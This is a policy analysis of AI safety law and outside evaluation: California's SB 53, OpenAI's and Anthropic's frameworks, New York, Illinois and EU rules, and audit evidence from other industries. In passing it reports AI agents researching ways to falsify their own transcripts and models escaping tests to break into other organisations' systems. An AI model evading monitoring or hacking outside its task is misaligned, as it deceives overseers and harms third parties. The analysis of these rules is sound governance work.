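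SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts to stop employees who work on serious safety risks from telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or about a violation of the law. Outside assessors do not seem to have this whistleblower protection. An OpenAI engineer who learned that monitoring had failed in a way that created such a danger could report it to the attorney general despite a confidentiality agreement. An Apollo researcher who heard about the failure from the engineer would have to look for protection in other laws or in Apollo's contract. A small amendment could extend the protection to assessors, whom developers increasingly present as independent checks.

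Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most incidents on SB 53's list involve injury or death, but developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The July attack on Hugging Face might qualify, because during a test of hacking the agents researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. The public could not easily find out whether OpenAI reported it, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

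### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is designed to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of several AI laws. It states that it is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, and it also summarises the company's safety framework for the European Union.

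Both discuss outside experts, but in different terms.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of a model | OpenAI "will work with third-parties", if it deems deeper testing warranted and this is "available and feasible" | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input", which "may include independent third-party evaluators" |
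| Outside tests of safeguards | OpenAI "will work with third parties", if it deems the tests warranted and good testers are available | The input may include such tests for models near or at a new risk tier |
| Independent opinions for the Safety Advisory Group | The group "may opt to get" them | The input may include them |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers agents that substantially advance what AI can do | Covers some, for risks from evading oversight |

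The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI staff. It reviews the evidence on each model, along with any advice from outside experts, and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

OpenAI decides whether the conditions in its voluntary framework apply, which narrows the gap between "will" and "may". If it never deems an outside test warranted, it never has to arrange one. But suppose the Safety Advisory Group concludes in writing that a new model needs an outside biology test, a qualified tester is available, and OpenAI launches without the test to beat a competitor. OpenAI would have broken its voluntary framework but not its compliance framework, which it publishes under SB 53 and which the law penalises it for breaking.

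Not For Private Gain calls the compliance framework "watered-down". Besides the wording on third parties, the group objects that the compliance framework omits a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two danger levels. It also says the compliance framework no longer makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

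The criticism is fair on those points, but the compliance framework is stronger elsewhere. It covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, while the voluntary framework leaves persuasion to other policies. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring them down. OpenAI must also assess the document at least once a year and present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release under the agreement with California. OpenAI was evidently willing to make some firm promises in a document the state can enforce, but it made no firm promise of outside testing.

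OpenAI's compliance framework may be weakest in its coverage of internal models. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's document says it applies to internal models in some cases, with respect to risks from circumventing oversight. It therefore treats the law's example as the only risk from internal use that it has to cover. If a careless employee used an internal model to design a pathogen, that would be a different risk, and the attorney general could argue that the law covers it even if OpenAI's framework does not.

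### Legal caution or a weaker promise

The wording on third parties has two plausible explanations. OpenAI may intend to keep using outside testers but not want to owe a penalty whenever an arrangement falls through. Or it may want the freedom to use them less.

Most of the evidence is consistent with caution. SB 53 offers no good-faith defence for failing to comply with a framework, so a competent lawyer would prefer "may". OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the compliance framework. OpenAI says the voluntary framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. It also continued to use outsiders after May, letting investigators in after the July attack and signing four agreements with assessors in November.

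A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, may have strengthened the case for caution. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as its first with "High" cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by launching it without the safeguards against a misaligned model that the voluntary framework called for at that level. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the breach as one that "some have claimed", and California's November lawsuit against OpenAI was brought under other laws.

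Three months after that dispute, OpenAI published a separate compliance framework with looser wording. OpenAI's lawyers would have learned from the dispute that critics were reading its voluntary framework as a set of legal duties, though the timing doesn't prove that the dispute led to the new framework.

The evidence for dilution is that OpenAI has not kept the voluntary framework up to date. OpenAI said it would review the framework at least once a year and expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity. *Not For Private Gain* says that OpenAI had not updated the framework by then, so it was improvising the safeguards for Astra when it should have been following rules written in advance.

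OpenAI did act, however, pausing some of Astra's training and testing and saying in August that it would rewrite the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. That is a large increase, and OpenAI had no legal duty to accept it. A company trying to escape its voluntary commitments would probably not have done so.

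So OpenAI's motive was more likely legal caution, but the promise is weaker either way. If OpenAI stopped using outside evaluators next year, it would not break any promise in the framework that SB 53 enforces. The rewritten voluntary framework will help test whether caution was the motive, because legal caution gives OpenAI less reason to change "will" to "may" there.

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework may have more legal force than the company intends. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework arguably fits that definition even though OpenAI has named another document as its SB 53 framework. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices. A court might still decide that a company may choose which document counts, since otherwise every internal protocol could lead to penalties.

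The ban on false statements is easier to apply because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxed research environments and close monitoring of internal models. If OpenAI knew that this monitoring did not exist, the attorney general could seek a penalty even though the statement was in a web post rather than a framework.

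### What the rest of the industry promises

OpenAI's "may" is typical of the industry. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025, before OpenAI wrote its compliance framework. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published each company's score on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons.

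Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The paper uses this figure to show that companies could do much better without inventing new practices.

The gap was largest in governance, the category that includes audits. The median score there was 20%, but a company that combined the best practices would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which a company's own auditors check whether its staff follow the rules. Internal auditors keep the records that an outside auditor would want to see. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

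Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in provisions on major decisions, including whether to pause development. They accept that this flexibility may be practical while the science is unsettled, but it leaves outsiders unable to predict what a company will do or judge afterwards whether it did what it promised. They conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for helping others hold it to account.

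The scores measure what companies wrote, which the study warns may differ from what they do. A careless company with good drafters could outscore a careful one with a short document. The study also acknowledges that its benchmark is demanding for a young industry. But SB 53 makes companies' written promises enforceable, so for legal purposes the documents are the right thing to measure.

Even Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, has since weakened an important promise. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the February 2026 rewrite, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

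The new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when the race is close, which is when competitive pressure to cut corners is strongest. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful company take the lead.

OpenAI's voluntary framework has a comparable exception, which allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit the exception, but Stelling and colleagues warn that standards can fall across the industry when companies measure risk against their competitors.

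The rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy relies heavily on published risk reports like those METR has reviewed, but such reports still do not automatically receive outside review.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a separate compliance framework, which it published in December 2025. If only that document counts under SB 53, Anthropic can change its pause pledge without having to publish a justification.

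### New York and two Californian bills

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and New York followed it closely. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

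The RAISE Act does not require an independent audit either. A developer decides whether to hire an assessor, chooses which one, and publishes its own account of the assessor's work. An assessor's finding of a serious fault does not by itself stop a launch or lead to a penalty.

Two California bills from 2025 deal with outside assessors. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models as safe. Developers could have chosen whether to seek certification and which licensed organisation to use. A certified developer would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by its model. After a bad finding, it could have lost the certificate and, in later cases, the defence. The certifying organisations would have reported annually to the legislature and the attorney general.

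Under this design, companies have a reason to invite scrutiny that SB 53 does not give them, because a defence in court could be worth far more than $1 million. They also have a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's licence, but only after noticing that its certificates were too easy to get. By then, people injured by a badly certified model might have lost their best claim.

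AB 1405 would regulate auditors without requiring new audits. As introduced, it would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires. The public could look up enrolled auditors and report their misconduct. The bill leaves the choice of auditor, and the consequences of a bad finding about a model, to whichever law requires the audit. By itself it would do little, since SB 53 requires no audits. Combined with a law requiring audits, it would give the state a way to deal with conflicts of interest such as Accenture's joint business with Anthropic, which only critics and competitors police now.

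### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois SB 315 goes further than the laws in California and New York by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, two years before the date in California's abandoned draft. Because the duty is annual, a developer can't skip the audit in a year when it expects a bad result, as it could under any of the voluntary arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

If there are too few qualified auditors by 2028, large consultancies will probably do much of the auditing, often for companies that are also their clients or partners. Conflict-of-interest rules like those in AB 1405 would then matter more in Illinois than in California.

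An annual audit's effect depends on how its findings are published and acted on. If the developer picks the auditor and publishes only a summary, readers will have to rely largely on the developer's account, much as they do with system cards today. Publishing the auditor's own conclusions would let readers compare auditors and notice one that never finds fault. Bad findings also need consequences, such as a deadline for repairs and a penalty for missing it. Otherwise a developer could receive the same criticism every year and keep paying for audits without fixing the problem.

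The auditor also needs a standard that a company can fail. OpenAI's compliance framework says only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts, so an auditor would have to report that OpenAI complied with that section whether it had invited ten evaluators or none. With the voluntary framework, the auditor could check whether OpenAI had deemed outside testing warranted, whether a tester was available and whether the test took place. If lawmakers require audits against frameworks that companies write themselves, they also need to set the minimum commitments those frameworks must contain.

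## The EU's rule on independent external evaluators

An existing European Union rule requires developers that have accepted it to have outside evaluators test their most capable models just before they go on sale, unless one of two exceptions applies. California's SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

### A binding law and a voluntary code

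The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Companies must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of such a model. They must also evaluate the model to help assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to a Commission question-and-answer page.

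Article 55, which contains most of these duties, requires evaluation but does not require outsiders to do it. The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes the Code as a guide to showing compliance with the Act, but says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore still find that a company had broken the law even if it followed the Code fully.

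Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence. If a signatory launched a model without the outside evaluation it had promised, the Commission would have to show that the company had breached a duty under the Act, such as the duty to evaluate its model properly. But the signatory would find it hard to dispute this, because it had chosen to prove its compliance by following the Code.

### Who signed, and what Meta must show instead

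The signatories include Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the Commission's list as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering in April 2026. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rule on outside evaluators. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

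Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, which it said created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says a company may show compliance through other appropriate methods. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way.

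Meta could hire outside evaluators without signing the code. It could also argue that its own tests are just as rigorous and explain what makes up for their lack of independence, such as a testing team that does not report to the people launching the model. The Commission would then have to judge that argument. Meta therefore has more freedom than a signatory but knows less in advance about what the Commission will accept.

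### When outsiders must test a model

The rule's central requirement is that signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the company's own tests. A methodology review like METR's for gpt-oss would not be enough by itself, because the evaluators have to run tests.

The rule applies separately to each systemic risk. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that hires biologists to test for the first risk must still satisfy the rule for the other three.

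The rule has two exceptions. A company needs no outside evaluation for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It may also go ahead without one if it looked for qualified evaluators early and could not appoint any, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company appoints the evaluators. The Decoder reported that the first draft of the Code mentioned the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, as a possible tester before release.

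### Who counts as independent, and what they may see

An evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" and be free from its control in reaching conclusions. This does not rule out payment, but a small nonprofit that got most of its income from one developer would probably fail the test. Accenture would probably pass the dependence test despite its joint business with Anthropic, because it is far too large to depend on one AI company. However, the definition also calls for suitable conflict-of-interest policies, and the AI Office could object to Accenture on that ground.

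Evaluators must also be qualified, meaning they have "significant domain expertise" in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security. They must agree to protect any confidential information they need for their work.

The rule calls for more than the black-box access that most evaluators get. Evaluators should, "as appropriate", be able to examine a model's internal activity, raw outputs and chain of thought, and use the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must give them relevant training data, earlier test results and enough computing power. It may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's responses without their permission.

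The Code suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. None of OpenAI's outside testers had continuous access to o3 for more than three weeks.

Once a model is on sale, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct. A company can normally delay publication of these evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days, whereas OpenAI's published contract excerpts set no deadline for approving a tester's report.

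That limit does not clearly protect evaluators who work before the launch. Under the Code, a company should pass on their reports in a way that lets them "maintain control over the publication of their findings" but also respects existing confidentiality obligations. A company could argue that its non-disclosure agreement comes first.

### What the AI Office and the public learn

A signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. The report contains the company's case that the risks are acceptable, all relevant test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, the access each evaluator had, and the company's reasons for choosing them. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as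 long as it sends an interim version first.

The report must also explain "whether and how" the evaluators' input informed the decision to go ahead. The company owes this response to the regulator, not to the public or the evaluators. The evaluators cannot stop a launch. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the AI Office may not learn of a serious objection until the day the model goes on sale. The AI Office can still order a company to withdraw a model, but that would achieve little for an open model like gpt-oss.

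The public gets much less information. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. These summaries contain "high-level descriptions" of the results, and signatories can remove sensitive commercial information. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls even these summaries a significant improvement, because several companies had never published a safety framework and many had left safety tests out of their reports.

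The Code does not require a company to tell the public that it has claimed an exception. SB 53's disclosure rule partly fills this gap for large developers that launch the same model in California.

### A slightly stronger model

Suppose a signatory called Merrow wants to release Merrow 4.1, a modest improvement on Merrow 4. Both models were trained with enough computing power to count as systemic-risk models.

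Merrow first has to decide whether Merrow 4 can serve as the "safe reference model". Merrow 4 meets all four conditions: it went through the full risk assessment, Merrow judged its risks acceptable, the AI Office has its Model Report, and nothing has since cast doubt on its safety.

Merrow then compares the two models on each risk. It must check whether the new model could cause harm in a materially different way, whether it scores higher on relevant tests, and whether any other known difference makes it more dangerous. The new model's scores should be no higher than the other model's, within a "negligible margin of error", though Merrow may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk. In this example, each test has 200 questions.

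| Risk | Merrow 4 | Merrow 4.1 | Other relevant change | Does Merrow need outside evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | 61% | 62% | None | Not if a larger test confirms the result |
| Cyberattacks | 40% | 52% | None | Yes |
| Loss of control | 45% | 45% | Works unsupervised for a day instead of an hour | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | 55% | 54% | None | Not if a larger test confirms the result |

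A rise of 12 points on cyberattacks is not negligible. The loss-of-control scores are equal, but a model that works alone for a whole day has far more time to do damage before anyone notices, so Merrow should not claim the exception.

The biology result is harder to judge. With 200 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.9 points if the results are independent. A one-point rise could easily be chance, but the true rise could be as large as 10 points. The Code requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for such errors. If Merrow used 2,000 questions, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points, and a difference near zero would be much better evidence that the models are alike. The same applies to manipulation.

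Merrow now needs evaluators for cyberattacks and loss of control. It could publish a call and leave it open for 20 business days, which is the Code's own example of a proper search. With another 20 for the tests, that makes eight weeks, so Merrow would be wise to begin while it is still training the model. Suppose it finds a cyber firm but nobody qualified to test for loss of control. Its Model Report would have to contain:

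- for biology and manipulation, a justification of why Merrow 4 is a safe reference and why Merrow 4.1 is similarly safe, with the scores and any other differences;
- for loss of control, an explanation of how it searched and why it could not appoint anyone, and a case for release that allows for the missing evaluation;
- for cyberattacks, its reasons for choosing the firm, the access it gave, any available report and how the findings affected the launch.

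If Merrow 4 later turned out to be unsafe, Merrow would have six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped.

### Whether the exceptions swallow the rule

In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Siméon Campos of SaferAI calls the similar-model exception a "pretty broad ranging clause". A company that uses it for a given risk also doesn't have to give outsiders free access after the launch. If the model is similarly safe overall, the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report either, so the public learns least about the models that outsiders have not tested.

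The exception is also less strict than it sounds in summaries. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes it as covering a model "already proven comparably safe", but the developer makes the comparison, chooses the tests and can launch before anyone else has accepted the result. If the tests are too easy, both models may score 97% even though one is much more dangerous. The Code calls for state-of-the-art tests, which should exclude easy ones, but the developer initially decides whether its tests qualify.

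A series of small updates is a more serious problem. Merrow 4.1 can become the reference for Merrow 4.2, and 4.2 for 4.3, because the definition does not require outsiders to have tested the reference model. If each release gained two points and Merrow dismissed each gain as minor, the fifth release would score ten points above the original without any outside evaluation. A model on sale before the Code's publication can also be a reference, even if no outsider ever tested it for the risk in question.

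The drafters wanted scrutiny to be proportionate to risk. Campos uses Anthropic's three sizes of Claude model to explain the exception. If a company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and protects Sonnet and Haiku in similar ways, it can focus on Opus. Repeating every outside test on two weaker models would take up evaluators' time and reveal little. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs acknowledge difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but consider it the best framework of its kind.

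This answer works well for weaker models in the same family and fairly well for major launches, because a company that advertises its new flagship as a great advance would struggle to tell the AI Office that it is no more capable than the last one. But with frequent small updates, companies could use the exception so often that the rule would rarely apply. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring companies to compare each update with the last model that outsiders tested. It will also have the companies' justifications on file if it wants to check for a pattern.

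### Whether there are enough evaluators

The failed-search exception is the drafters' main answer to the shortage of evaluators, since a company does not have to cancel a launch because every qualified firm is busy. Small companies can also ask the AI Office for support. The Code's standard for expertise, which covers evaluation teams in general, is fairly flexible. A person can qualify by holding a relevant doctorate, having designed a widely used test, or having worked in the field for three years.

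However, a company can cause its own shortage of evaluators. If it offers little money, demands strict control over publication and wants results in a week, good evaluators will decline. The AI Office should therefore ask what terms the company offered, not just how long it advertised. An evaluator the company turned away could also use the Commission's complaint tool.

The European Commission is trying to settle what independence and qualifications evaluators need. In its invitation to an expert workshop on the subject, it called suitable requirements critical to the credibility of the system. The Commission is also building its own capacity. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and Alessandro Abate of Oxford University is its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)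 reports that the Commission is preparing secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself. These efforts may worsen the shortage in the short run, because the Commission needs the same specialists as the companies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

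Under *Article 92* of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, either because a company's documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* summary. Detailed rules on access, experts and fining procedures took effect on 10 August. Unlike any evaluator in the voluntary arrangements, these experts are not chosen by the company and cannot be dismissed by it.

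The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler dates them to the 24th. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on the 26th that more than 30 companies had received them.

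Some requests concerned copyright and training data. Others, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission asked what access companies had offered to outside evaluators and what they had done about the evaluators' safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital. OpenAI answered the second question voluntarily for gpt-oss. A company that ignores the Commission's request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to the same maximum, according to Mondaq.

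On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes him as adding that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the Commission had their replies by 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not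 fined either company.

The Act exempts some research, and the two companies may argue that the exemption covers their internal tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment. Even if the Commission wins that argument, the rule on outside evaluators would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model in that attack was an internal one. The Code requires a full assessment, with outside evaluators, before a model goes on the market. While a model is in development, the Code calls for "lighter-touch" tests, which the company can run alone.

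## Evidence from hiring software, factories and chemical plants

The European and Illinois rules are too new to show whether compulsory outside checks change what AI companies do, but other industries have longer records. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023. Highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire outside auditors since 1996. American chemical makers have run a voluntary environmental and safety programme since 1989 and made outside certification compulsory for members in 2005.

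### How New York's bias audit works

Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools, which are programs that score, rank or screen people for a job or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must post the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Candidates must get ten business days' notice, as Thrift (2026) explains in *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real*.

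The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

Suppose an employer's software decides which applicants get an interview.

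| Group | Applicants | Interviews | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 112 | 28% | 0.70 |

The women's ratio is 28 / 40, or 0.70. American regulators and courts often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could post the 0.70 and keep using the software.

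The employer may also have some choice over the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets an audit leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the public summary discloses it. If the software selected 40 of 100 men and only 10 of 100 women for interviews in the spring, leaving out the spring would raise the women's ratio to 0.85. A reader of the summary would know that the spring was missing, but not that including it would have pushed the ratio below 0.80.

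Impact ratios are also unstable for small groups. If 40% of the men get interviews, and three of ten applicants from another group do, that group's ratio is 0.75. One more interview would raise it to 1.00. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list impact ratios and data reliability among the parts of the law that need attention. They have studied many of the audits, but they also have a commercial interest in the subject because they work for Eticas, an audit firm that has built software for complying with the law.

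The ratio doesn't measure whether the software picks good candidates, and a program that chose people at random would score close to 1. But it is simple, and anyone with the data can recalculate it, which isn't true of most tests of advanced AI models.

### Employers that decide the law does not apply

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found 13 notices and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit the students could find.

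The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, because Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, covering only cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can decide that the score doesn't carry the most weight and that the law therefore doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone about that decision.

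An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell which explanation is true.

The employer's discretion also makes the published audits look better. Nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring software is that fair, but an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that it never needed an audit. Posting a ratio of 0.70 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, while the city's fine for a first violation is at most $500.

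The city's enforcement did little to change this calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The staff called them "potential" because they, too, had to work out whether the law covered each tool.

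DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller newsletter reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints could not make up for this, because applicants often didn't know that software had screened them.

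The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, so enforcement may improve. The law was still in force in August 2026, when Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reviewed the rules on AI in employment. New York has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The study may lead to better rules, but employers can still decide for themselves whether they need an audit. Illinois has instead prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and required employers to give notice of its use.

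### Factories that hired their own auditors

The audits in Gujarat had a much clearer scope and much heavier penalties but still produced false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied the audit system and then tested a replacement in a randomised experiment (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Gujarat's High Court had set up the audits because government inspections weren't controlling pollution. Each year, a factory with high pollution potential had to hire a private firm to audit it. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured what came out of the factory's pipes and chimneys, and sent its report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

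The safeguards were strong on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reporting and close a factory that failed to submit a report.

But factories chose their auditors and paid them directly, an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time), although the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors presumably recorded readings they had never taken. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and hardly looked at them.

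The researchers checked the reports by sending independent engineers, unannounced, to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For suspended particulate matter, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of factories, while the engineers found readings in that range at only 19%. A reading just under the limit was convenient to invent because it showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

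Across all the pollutants, about 29 of every 100 audit readings falsely showed a factory as compliant.

### The reform and its effects

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest with the ordinary system. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
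- Auditors got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks, half of the total, earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

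False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from roughly 29 to between 5 and 6 per 100 readings.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, which helps test whether the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new rules. A stricter comparison, which measured each firm's reports against the backchecks, found a difference in the same direction but was less certain because it had far fewer readings. The firms evidently knew how to take an accurate reading, and did so more often once a factory could no longer replace them.

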